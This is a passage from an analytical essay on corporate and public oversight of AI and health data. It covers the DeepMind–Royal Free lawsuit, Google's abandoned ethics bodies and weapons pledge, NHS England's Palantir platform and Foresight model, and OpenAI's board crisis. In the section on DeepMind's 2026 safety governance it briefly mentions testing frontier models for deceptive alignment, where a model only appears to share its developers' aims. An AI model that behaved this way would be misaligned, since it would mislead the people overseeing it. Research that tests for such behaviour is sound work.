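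Williams rejected the claimants' principle that every medical record is automatically private. Under that principle, a hospital could infringe someone's rights by sending a harmless letter to the wrong address. And if someone tweets about a broken ankle on the way to hospital, the news doesn't become private when they arrive.

This is sensible for a single stray letter, but less satisfactory for a deliberate transfer of 1.6 million people's records. Williams held that the number of people did not strengthen the claim, because the court had to consider what each of them could show. The ICO had been able to assess the collection as a whole and find it excessive, but the lawsuit had no equivalent step.

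The Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. The judges started from the principle that people can normally expect privacy in their medical notes, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) reports, but they agreed that not every message about every patient would be serious enough to support a claim. Panopticon's *Prismall in the Court of Appeal* (2024) says that "the main reason" the appeal failed was that some patients would have published the information themselves. The judges found the defendants' reliance on patients' interviews unattractive but accepted the legal point. Prismall's barristers, Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024), quote the judges as saying that a representative claim of this kind is "always going to be very difficult to bring".

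### What the courts did not decide

The companies won, but neither court decided whether DeepMind's use of the records was lawful. Williams ended the case before a trial and before Google and DeepMind had filed a defence. She wrote that she was "not concerned with" whether some patients would have viable claims if a court considered their individual circumstances.

Williams's preliminary views on direct care didn't entirely favour either side. She thought the claimants had a realistic prospect of showing that a transfer about 16 months before the launch was not for direct care. For the purposes of the hearing, she assumed that up to 12 months of storage was not for direct care either. But she thought the testing was "clearly an aspect of direct care", disagreeing with both Denham and Caldicott.

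She relied on Hughes's account of the testing, in which hospital clinicians compared Streams with their existing systems for roughly 200 to 300 patients whom the kidney team was already treating. The defendants said the ICO had misunderstood this when it described DeepMind as processing 1.6 million people's data for testing. But according to the ICO's letter, the Royal Free itself had said that the tests required the records.

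The smaller number helps the companies' case in one way, because it means very few people's records were opened. But it also makes Powles and Hodson's question about what the rest of the records were for more pressing.

According to Hughes, the data was transferred early because the hospital already had a feed to University College London for an earlier kidney project, and found it more efficient to redirect that feed to DeepMind than to close it and build another. The partners had also expected to launch much sooner than they did.

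Hughes also gave details about the deletion of records. On the hospital's instructions, DeepMind had deleted records from before about November 2014, and a further deletion in November 2019 left only data from 1 January 2018 onwards. At about that time, two months after moving its contract to Google, the hospital stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury, the purpose it had shared the records for. It had stopped using the app altogether by the end of January 2023. The public had not learned all of this from the partners' announcements, but Hughes never faced cross-examination at a trial.

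Prismall could in theory have asked only for a declaration that the companies had acted unlawfully, leaving patients to claim damages separately. 5 Essex Chambers' *Abysmal for Prismall* (2023) notes that the Supreme Court had seen "no legitimate objection" to a similar approach in *Lloyd*. But Williams observed that this approach would have been uneconomic here. A funder has little reason to pay for a declaration that brings in no money, so nobody could profitably ask a court to decide the question that mattered most to the public, which was whether the companies had acted unlawfully.

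English competition law avoids much of this problem by letting a specialist tribunal award damages to a whole group without calculating each person's loss. The law firm Hausfeld argues that the government should look again at extending that system to data protection. The change would make large claims easier to bring, but claimants would still have to prove that the company broke the law.

### Who paid

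The Royal Free paid no fine, but it had to commission the audit, revise its procedures and answer to the ICO for two years. It also took most of the official blame. Google and DeepMind paid lawyers to defend the case in two courts, though a winning party can usually recover part of its costs. They got some bad publicity and accepted small changes to a contract. No regulator or court ordered them to pay compensation or delete any data.

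LCM Funding UK took the main financial risk on the patients' side. It had backed a claim that failed twice, and the High Court had added it to the case so that the court could order the funder to contribute to the other side's costs.

The patients received nothing. Those with sensitive records may still have had good individual claims, but each would have needed to pay for a lawyer, and Prismall's side had warned the High Court that a new claim might face problems with time limits. The companies had also used Prismall's interview about his transplant as evidence against his claim to privacy.

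## Google's and DeepMind's other oversight bodies

Google shut down another oversight body around the same time as the health panel. In April 2019, the month The Wall Street Journal reported the panel's disputes with the company, Google cancelled a new advisory council on AI about a week after announcing it. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* discussed the two closures together and concluded that shutting down both "certainly isn't a good look for Google".

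As far as the public knows, none of Google's other promises of this kind limits it today: an ethics board promised in 2014, DeepMind's attempt to become legally independent, the advisory council, and a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Two closures in a month could be a coincidence, but this longer record makes the end of the health panel look like part of a pattern. The causes were different each time, though, and the evidence of commercial pressure is much better in some cases than in others.

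### The ethics board of 2014

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to guard against abuse of the technology. The public learned about the board from a leak to a news site, not from either company. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on a board. They wrote that the board might have been a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to save "humanity from extinction". They also noted that Google had just bought seven robotics companies in a month, including one with US military contracts.

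Outsiders still know little about the board. Senior people at DeepMind confirmed that it existed, but for years the company would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. According to one critic's 2026 timeline, the board met once, informally, in 2015, and the company then more or less abandoned it. That account is consistent with the company's silence, but it is one person's summary, not a record of the board's work.

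The most detailed account comes from Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*. He and Julia Powles had earlier written the critical study of the Royal Free deal. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously. One told him that before the sale, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. Under the agreement, the Ethics Board would control the core technology if DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual tasks as well as a person or better. Another source said that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

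If Hodson's source was right, the Ethics Board had far more power on paper than the health panel, which could only publish its complaints. But the agreement he describes would have had serious weaknesses. It would take effect only once AGI existed, which the two sides might never agree had happened, and until then it would not cover ordinary products. A board that included all three DeepMind founders might restrain Google, but it was not much of an independent check on DeepMind. And once the sale went through, Google owned the other party to the contract, so it could in principle have had both sides release each other from it.

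The evidence for another condition of the sale is better because Hassabis described it publicly. According to The Verge, he told *Wired* in 2015 that the terms prevented anyone from using DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Outsiders have only a founder's description of the contract, not its text, so they can't tell how broad the ban was or who could waive it.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

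DeepMind's founders also wanted a strong form of entrenchment, a legal structure that would keep Google from controlling the company alone. But they were negotiating from a weak position. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, according to Hodson, spending £200 million on staff and charging other Alphabet companies only £54 million for its services.

DeepMind negotiated with Google for years over gaining more independence. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* summarises a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, which said the founders had suggested giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit. Drawing on the same story, Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that a partial spinout was another option. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over and that Google had turned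 it down. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

These details come from the press, not from published documents, but Hassabis has since confirmed on the record that he tried. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes him from *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind. Hassabis said he had wanted to ensure safety in a "trustless" way, one that did not depend on the good intentions of whoever was in charge. He came to think this was unrealistic, because a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch" and rules fixed years in advance would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. So he decided to earn the trust of Google's leaders and be part of their discussions when safety questions came up.

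Hassabis's argument is stronger than it may sound, because the health panel had a budget, access and clever members and still declined to judge the Royal Free transfer. But Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind in 2026, makes the good point that an executive at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives, since he owns shares, likes his colleagues and thinks of himself as part of the company. Turner also points out that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after Google had refused the alternative. That is a reason to be slightly suspicious of the philosophy, though it doesn't make it wrong.

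There is no public evidence that Google had ever agreed to let DeepMind become legally independent, so its refusal did not clearly break a promise. The refusal does show how a parent company can respond when a subsidiary asks for a binding limit on its owner. Commercial pressure is the natural explanation, since Google was paying for DeepMind's losses and wanted some return on its money, but the full reasons are not public.

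### The advisory council of 2019

Google created the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to guide its "responsible development of AI". According to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019), the council was planned to have eight members and meet four times in 2019. It was to discuss topics including how AI can help authoritarian states, why algorithms produce different results for different groups of people, and whether Google should do military work. Several appointments caused an outcry, and on 4 April Google told Vox that it was cancelling the council, which was barely more than a week old.

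This case is weak evidence about commercial pressure. The council never met, so it could not object to a product or cost Google any money. It ended because of protests over its members, and a company might drop a badly chosen charity committee for the same reason.

The episode mostly shows how lightly Google held the commitment. It could have replaced the disputed members or asked an outside organisation to nominate new ones, but it chose to have no council. The plan was also thin from the start. The council was supposed to advise on AI across all of Google, yet it would have met no more often than the health panel, which examined one small unit.

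The company wanted advice from the outsiders on both bodies but gave them no power over its decisions. Hodson reports that Mike Bracken resigned from the health panel in December 2017 because he thought it was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. Bracken had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers powers like those of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed, according to several people familiar with the event. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, the panel's chair, answered that reviewers who could speak freely provided "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected.

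### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google made its best-known promise about AI under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 it was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts that roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue.

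The list had four items, which EFF, a digital rights group, set out after Google deleted them:

1. weapons;
2. surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms;
3. technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
4. technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The ban on weapons covered only technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, so Google could sell general computing services to an army without obviously breaking it. In 2021 the company took on Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that includes the military. The Verge reported that some employees believed this work violated the principles.

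Even so, the list had some effect. Turner credits it with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion government contract in 2018. The exclusions lasted for more than six years. In February 2024, Google still promised on its website that there were "specific application areas we will not pursue" (Google, 2024).

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. It announced the new principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote, and presented the change as part of a regular review of its policies. A spokesperson referred reporters who asked about the deletion to the post, and *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) quotes the post's main argument, that "democracies should lead in AI development". The post also said that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

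Critics objected mostly to the loss of specific commitments. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted that Google had previously said it would not design or deploy technologies whose purpose contravened human rights principles, but now said it would use due diligence to "align with" such principles. The centre called the new wording "almost meaningless". *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the privacy organisation EPIC, also criticised the new language as vague. An employee or a journalist could compare a contract with the old list and argue that Google had broken its word, but only Google can see whether its due diligence was any good.

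Senator Markey's office (2025) wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to explain the decision and say whether Google was developing anything that could be considered a weapon. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had left Google in 2023, told an interviewer he was "very disappointed". He had no inside information, but speculated that Google feared how the Trump administration would treat it if it refused to make weapons.

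The timing gives Hinton's guess some support. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google changed the principles a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. That would make the pressure political. But it may also have been commercial, since governments are large customers and a company known for refusing military work may lose business. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018. Political and commercial pressure are hard to separate when the government that can punish a company is also its customer.

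Hassabis defended the change in an interview that Turner quotes, saying that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. This is a reasonable argument for reconsidering a promise from 2018. Turner objects that a company can work with democratic governments and still refuse particular uses, which seems right, though refusing might lose it some contracts.

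Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. This claim is much harder to defend. The old document did have a principle called "Be socially beneficial", under which Google would consider a broad range of factors. But it also had a list of exclusions, which are supposed to prevent case-by-case weighing of benefits and harms, and Hassabis helped to announce the list's removal.

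### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026, Google signed a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to reject classified work. Turner quotes press reports of some of the terms. The parties agreed that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

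Turner, who campaigned against the deal for months and resigned over it, describes it as having no restrictions on these uses. That is slightly too strong, because a written statement of what both sides intend might carry some weight in a dispute. But he is right about the main point, since the reported terms would give Google no power to stop the Pentagon from using the AI in a way that the clause advises against.

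DeepMind had also signed a public pledge in 2018, along with Hassabis and Shane Legg, to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence that the military has put Google's models into such a weapon. But Turner expects the models to run on secure military systems that Google can't observe. If they do, the people who signed the pledge may not be able to tell whether they are keeping it.

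Before the deal, Turner had spent his vacation days drafting an alternative. He proposed that Google's chief scientist appoint a review body of seven senior staff, with two seats for the cloud division, which sells the contracts. The body could delay a deal for at most ten days. Management could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose each time management did so. To dissolve the body, management would have to give advance notice and reveal which of its findings remained unresolved.

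The rule on dissolution is a clever response to the way the health panel ended. It would not have saved the panel, but it would have made closing it more embarrassing. A weak point was that everything in the plan depended on the chief scientist, Jeff Dean. According to Turner, Dean did not take up the idea. Dean left Google in August 2026 to found a startup. Turner also sent the plan to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff, but Turner never learned what they thought of it. He concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but thinks Google could then have walked away.

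### A contract that Google gave up

Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon drone contest, two months before it signed the classified deal, is the best evidence against a simple story of decline. The company had entered the $100 million prize contest to build technology for directing swarms of drones by voice. The system would turn a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into digital instructions for the drones, according to The Next Web. Google's entry was among the successful ones, but the company told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was dropping out.

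Google officially attributed its withdrawal from a Pentagon drone swarm contest to a lack of "resourcing". But records show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google's published ban on weapons had ended a year earlier. So it seems that Google's own reviewers could still stop a military project with substantial funding, even without a public rule to cite.

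Google didn't advertise this review, which suggests it was more than public relations but also means it gives the public little assurance. People outside Google learned about it only because Bloomberg saw the records, and they can't tell how many other projects the reviewers examined or how often managers overruled them.

The drone contest and the classified deal may also be less contradictory than they look. A reviewer can easily see what is wrong with a contract for steering drone swarms, but has much less to object to in a contract for "any lawful government purpose", which doesn't list the uses. Turner makes roughly this argument, which suggests that internal review works best on narrow projects and may miss the broad agreements that matter more.

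### DeepMind's safety governance in 2026

Most of the remaining oversight at Google and DeepMind is internal. Google still has AI principles, and it has published a yearly report on its AI work since 2019. Laurie Richardson, who runs trust and safety at Google, and Helen King, DeepMind's vice president for responsibility, introduced the latest one in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Google said in its 2025 submission to the OECD that it tests its most advanced models for abilities that would make serious misuse more likely. It also looks for signs of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. DeepMind also has a safety framework for such dangers.

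DeepMind now does more technical safety work than it did in 2014, and that work has some value even though the company does it itself. But Google's managers decide what to test, what to publish and what to do about the results. None of these arrangements gives an outsider the access that the health reviewers had.

DeepMind's leadership also changed in August 2026, when Hassabis stepped back from running the company and became its chair. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the reorganisation followed delays to Google's models and a series of departures. Axios described mounting pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, now runs DeepMind day to day and reports directly to Pichai, but does not have the title of chief executive.

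*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers worry the "longstanding firewall" between DeepMind and Google is breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that London remained central and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. It is too early to tell who is right. Hassabis may still have considerable influence as chair. But he had given up on binding structures in favour of personal trust and a say in decisions, and that kind of safeguard lasts only as long as the person relying on it keeps their position.

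## Later NHS data projects: Palantir's platform and the Foresight model

Google could drop most of its promises without asking anyone. In two later NHS projects, a public body was in charge. NHS England, which oversees the health service nationally, was the data controller for the disputed records and told the public what the rules were. If promises are safer when no company can drop them alone, the promises in these projects should have lasted better.

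### From a £1 contract to a £330 million one

Palantir is an American company that sells software for combining and analysing data. It isn't a frontier lab, and the NHS didn't hire it to train AI models. The case can therefore show how well a public body polices a company's use of patient data, but it is weak evidence of whether a lab would hold back a dangerous model while its rivals pressed ahead.

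Palantir began working for the NHS in March 2020, helping to build a store of pandemic data for a nominal £1. A contract worth about £23 million followed that December. DeepMind's reviewers had worried about a similarly cheap start. In November 2023, a consortium led by Palantir won the contract for a permanent system, the Federated Data Platform, worth up to £330 million over seven years. NHS England says it ran an open competition with many assessors. Before the award, the legal campaign group Foxglove and the Doctors' Association UK had told Parliament that the process was "flawed", according to HSJ's *NHS England set to award controversial data contract next month*.

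The platform sits on top of the systems that hospitals already have. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) gives the example of scheduling an operation, when staff may have to search several systems to find out what the patient needs and which theatres are free. The platform brings this information together without copying everything into one central database. Each trust that joins has its own version and is the data controller for it. NHS England runs a national version.

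### The safeguards and who checks them

The terms described in NHS England's *Contract explainer* are much stricter than those of the Royal Free's 2015 agreement with DeepMind. Palantir is a data processor, and its only right is to provide the platform to NHS users. It can't market NHS data, even in anonymised form, or use it to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. The data must stay in the UK, and Palantir's staff abroad can't access personal data. In an extreme event, the NHS can take control of the service. Palantir can't drop any of these terms on its own, and a version of the contract is public.

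NHS England does most of the checking itself. It says one of its teams inspects the access logs every month. The ICO and Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, also reviewed a data protection impact assessment for part of the platform. Byrne also advises the programme through three independent groups but can't investigate or enforce anything. Before NHS England awarded the contract, she asked for clearer evidence of what the supplier could do with patient data and what would deter misuse.

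Outsiders can't inspect the system, so they depend heavily on these documents. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO about another project, noted in passing that NHS England had still not kept its promise to publish the platform's impact assessments.

### The access that the documents left out

NHS England collects some records, such as those on cancer waiting times, in identifiable form. It removes the identifying details in a separate area of the platform called the National Data Integration Tenant. The impact assessment for this area said only NHS staff could see identifiable information there.

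In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on internal documents about a new administrative role that would give outside contractors access to the area (Horton, 2026, *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns*). Louis Mosley of Palantir UK replied that the "unlimited" access mentioned in one document was a technical permission inside a single staging environment, and "not unlimited access to NHS patient data". The government told Parliament in a written answer that the impact assessments accounted for suppliers' administrative access and that this access had not been broadened (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*).

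Byrne, the National Data Guardian, had read the assessment and disagreed. On 3 June she wrote of the contractors' access, "We were not aware of this." NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification* admits that the assessment "contained an error" and apologises for the confusion. Three Palantir engineers had administrative access to support the platform around the clock. As of 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access for particular tasks. These engineers could access identifiable records, though NHS England said they did not do so routinely. NHS England promised to correct the assessment, updated its privacy notice and began looking for access it could safely remove. The admission attracted more press coverage at the end of July, after Byrne published her response to it.

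Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, told MPs on 16 June that she was "very sorry", but argued that the correction had "just improved the description of who has access", as Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reports. Her argument has some merit, because there is no public evidence that any engineer misused the access, and somebody has to maintain the system that removes the names. The word "hid" in Stan's *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* (2026) is perhaps too strong, since NHS England says its website had always mentioned that authorised supplier staff could have access for approved purposes.

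However, the description was one of the safeguards. Byrne and the ICO had reviewed an arrangement that didn't exist, and patients who read the assessment were misinformed about who could see their records. Monthly checks of the access logs would probably not have caught the mistake, because the engineers' access was authorised. Catching it required comparing the permissions with the published assurance, which apparently nobody did until journalists obtained the internal documents.

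The correction did not settle whether the engineers' access is technically necessary. NHS England maintains that it is, but the National Data Guardian (2026) wrote on 28 July that she could not verify this independently. On the public evidence, Palantir kept to its contract, and the false assurance came from NHS England.

### Disputed benefits

NHS England justified the platform by its expected benefits to patients, as the Royal Free had justified Streams. One dispute concerns Optica, a tool on the platform that helps staff plan when patients can leave hospital. The Health Foundation, a charity that studies health care, found "no noticeable improvement" in discharges associated with it. *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to* (Koopman, 2026) describes an unpublished reply by NHS England. Among long-stay patients, days lost to delayed discharge fell by 14.1 to 14.9 per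 cent at trusts that used Optica and rose by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent at trusts that did not. NHS England argued that the Health Foundation had included many shorter stays, which the tool isn't mainly designed for.

The objection is reasonable, because an average over many patients can hide a real effect on a few. But hospitals that adopt a new discharge tool may also be the ones already working hardest on discharge, so NHS England's comparison can't establish that Optica caused the fall. Other researchers can't check the analysis either, because NHS England hasn't published it.

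In July 2026 the statistics regulator warned NHS England and the health department about how they presented the benefits of Palantir's platform. BMJ Group's *Palantir* reports that NHS England's statistical teams had not cleared the figures before publication. Foxglove's *Tell your MP misleading claims about Palantir’s NHS Federated Data Platform* criticizes the claim that Chelsea and Westminster hospital had cleared 183,061 patients from its waiting list, pointing out that the list had grown by about 20,000 since the software arrived. Both figures could be true because new patients keep joining the list, but the first is misleading without the second.

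Twenty-nine trusts that NHS England had listed as benefiting from Palantir's platform told a newspaper that they didn't use it, according to *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting* (Stanciuc, 2026). *NHS England reportedly deletes misleading Palantir benefits list* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NHS England deleted the whole list of 137 trusts soon afterwards. A public body that has spent heavily on a system wants it to look successful, so it is not an ideal judge of its supplier.

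### The decision to continue

The contract committed NHS England for only three years, until March 2027. Ministers could then extend it by two years, and after that by one year twice. NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if the contract was going to end in March. Powell reports that two parliamentary committees recommended ending it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) named Palantir among the few large suppliers on which the public sector depends, and found the government "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence.

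On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would continue until 2029. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS contract in 2029, not now*, Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid being locked into any single technology. He didn't say whether Palantir could bid for the next contract. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS". Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, objected on behalf of Foxglove that ministers could have ended the contract but chose to prolong it.

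The timetable partly supports the critics. The government plans to start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take 18 months, which means finishing between January and June 2029. The present contract ends in March 2029, according to Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026). That leaves very little time to move hospitals to another system, and a later minister might be tempted to extend the contract using the two remaining one-year options. The association belongs to a coalition that wants the government to write an exit plan now. An independent review led by Imperial College London is also due to report in 2029, probably too late to influence the choice of supplier.

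*Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Frith told MPs in September that suspicion of Palantir was driving people to opt out of sharing NHS data, with about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months. But the national opt-out covers research and planning, and Byrne's June statement said it did not apply to the platform, which the NHS was using only to support care. She later removed this passage as outside the statement's subject. If the passage was accurate, opting out removed these patients' records from medical research but not from Palantir's platform.

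### A model trained on pandemic records

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a person's medical history, much as the language model behind a chatbot predicts the next word. In the original version, described in *Foresight* (2022), software first converts the text of patients' records into coded events, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a procedure. The model learns which events tend to follow others and gives a probability for each possible next event. It can then forecast as many further events as the researchers want.

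Researchers first tried Foresight on records from two NHS trusts, according to King's College London. They then trained a national version on the records of about 57 million people in England. *Foresight AI*, an NHS case study, reports that these records contain more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The researchers worked inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved users can analyse records under NHS control. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to the data or the model. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a research charity, arranged the researchers' access.

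NHS England had de-identified the records by replacing names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code, but the rest of each patient's record stayed linked. medConfidential points out that if a woman has given birth three times, the dates are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knew them could find the rest of her history. For this reason, the ICO's guidance treats such records as personal data.

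Some of the records came from general practices, which had shared them during the pandemic for Covid purposes only. When HDR UK publicised Foresight in May 2025, it presented the model as a way to predict heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses in general. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that doctors had released the data for Covid research, and that nobody had consulted them about training an AI model. Under NHS England's own procedure, an advisory group with members from both bodies should have reviewed any application to use this data. medConfidential searched the published minutes and found no sign that the group had done so. HDR UK had approved the work internally, as part of a wider project on Covid and heart disease.

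Minutes from 5 June 2025 record that NHS England suspended Foresight pending an investigation and abolished HDR UK's separate approval route. A week later, NHS England's advisory group on data declined to support most of the other projects waiting under that route.

### Whether Foresight was Covid research

The researchers acknowledged the restriction in their slides, *UK AI 2025*, which state that the data were available for "COVID-19 related research only" and that the model and its predictions would remain inside the secure environment. In a paper released in August 2026, they wrote that before the pause they had tested predictions of "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". They also had a serious reason for wanting everyone's records. Chris Tomlinson, one of the lead researchers, explains in pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'* that research often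 excludes minority groups and people with rare diseases, and that a model can't serve them if their records weren't in its training data. Members of the public had helped to approve the work, according to UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*.

This defence depends largely on the word "indirect". Covid can damage the heart, and the pandemic delayed treatment for many other illnesses, so some research on heart attacks surely qualifies. But if "indirect" is read broadly enough, it covers almost any illness since 2020 and the restriction excludes very little, so it mattered who interpreted it.

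medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* calls the Covid purpose "a fig leaf". It argues that if Foresight really was Covid research, the normal review would have been a formality, yet HDR UK never applied for one, even after the pause. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group also asks how officials could praise the model in 2025 when the researchers had not submitted any results for release from the secure environment.

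medConfidential is more convincing about the missing review than about people's motives. It accuses HDR UK of deception, but the evidence also fits researchers who relied on an old approval that nobody had properly limited. It treats an HDR UK email address for data requests as proof that the charity was a data controller, although a contact address doesn't show who makes the decisions. And the hopes for Foresight had some basis, because the researchers had published results from the earlier version. These results couldn't show that the national model worked, however, and the NHS case study still claims that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

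The BMA complained to the ICO. According to medConfidential, HDR UK told the regulator that NHS England had made all the decisions, and the ICO accepted that NHS England was the controller. The complaint against HDR UK then lapsed, much as the ICO had made no finding against DeepMind. The ICO does not appear to have published its report. Foresight was still paused in 2026.

### Comparison with the Royal Free

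| Case | Who discovered the problem | Who could stop the work | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Royal Free and DeepMind | Journalists, through a freedom of information request | The hospital; the ICO could also take enforcement action | The hospital continued under a new contract and signed an undertaking |
| Federated Data Platform | Journalists, from internal documents | NHS England and ministers | NHS England corrected its documents; ministers extended the contract |
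| Foresight | Doctors' bodies and campaigners, after the publicity | NHS England | NHS England suspended the project within weeks |

No official reviewer was the first to notice any of these problems, although the two later projects had far more reviewers than the Royal Free project did. The reviewers mostly read what the people running a project gave them. Byrne relied on an inaccurate assessment, and the advisory group on general practice data couldn't object to the application because it never received it.

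NHS England had the power to stop both later projects but used it only on Foresight, partly because the problems were different. Foresight's whole purpose was in doubt, whereas an inaccurate description of 36 engineers' access hardly required shutting down a national platform. NHS England could have withdrawn the engineers' access instead, and it did at least review that access.

The difficulty of stopping each project probably mattered too. No ward depended on Foresight, and the records and the model were both in NHS England's own environment, so NHS England only had to shut the researchers out. The Royal Free would have had to recover its records from a data centre that DeepMind was using. Ending Palantir's contract in 2027 would have meant replacing software that many hospitals had started to use, and no successor had been chosen.

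Public control kept the companies within limits. There is no public evidence that Palantir trained a model on NHS data, or that Amazon or Databricks saw the records behind Foresight. Commercial pressure also doesn't explain the inaccurate assessment or the stretched Covid purpose. But a public body that can enforce a restriction can often relax it too. medConfidential reports that in 2026 a new Direction (a formal government instruction to NHS England) authorised the reuse of the pandemic records for purposes other than Covid.

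## Oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

DeepMind's review panel could read contracts and publish complaints, but it couldn't stop anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have oversight bodies with far more formal power. Some can appoint and dismiss the people who run the company, and one can block the release of an AI model. If the panel failed because it lacked formal power, these bodies should do better.

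### How a charity came to control OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no shareholders and a board whose directors chose their own successors. Training large models soon cost far more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Microsoft became the largest investor. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors.

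Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who wrote a paper on these arrangements with Idan Reiter, doubts that anyone would have designed this structure from scratch. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, quotes his view that OpenAI deliberately chose only the original nonprofit and then had to fit its fundraising around it. Still, the structure strongly entrenched OpenAI's directors, because investors had no vote to remove them. Alphabet, by contrast, could overrule DeepMind because it owned the company.

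### The board's dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The board had the right to decide who ran OpenAI, but it couldn't make anyone work for the new chief executive. Microsoft had no vote, but it could offer jobs and computing power, and it had extensive rights to use OpenAI's technology. Many employees also had money at stake because they expected to sell some of their shares at a high price.

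This left the directors in an awkward position even if they cared only about the mission. The board kept its legal power throughout, but if the directors held firm, they might end up controlling an organisation with hardly any researchers, while the same people did the same work at Microsoft with no nonprofit above them.

People still disagree about why the board dismissed Altman. According to Gioino, it reportedly did so partly over safety, and Fried believes the directors thought Altman couldn't be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, but OpenAI published only a summary of the review, which makes the finding hard to check. In the spring of 2026, former directors testified in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk in May, but it was not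 deciding whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

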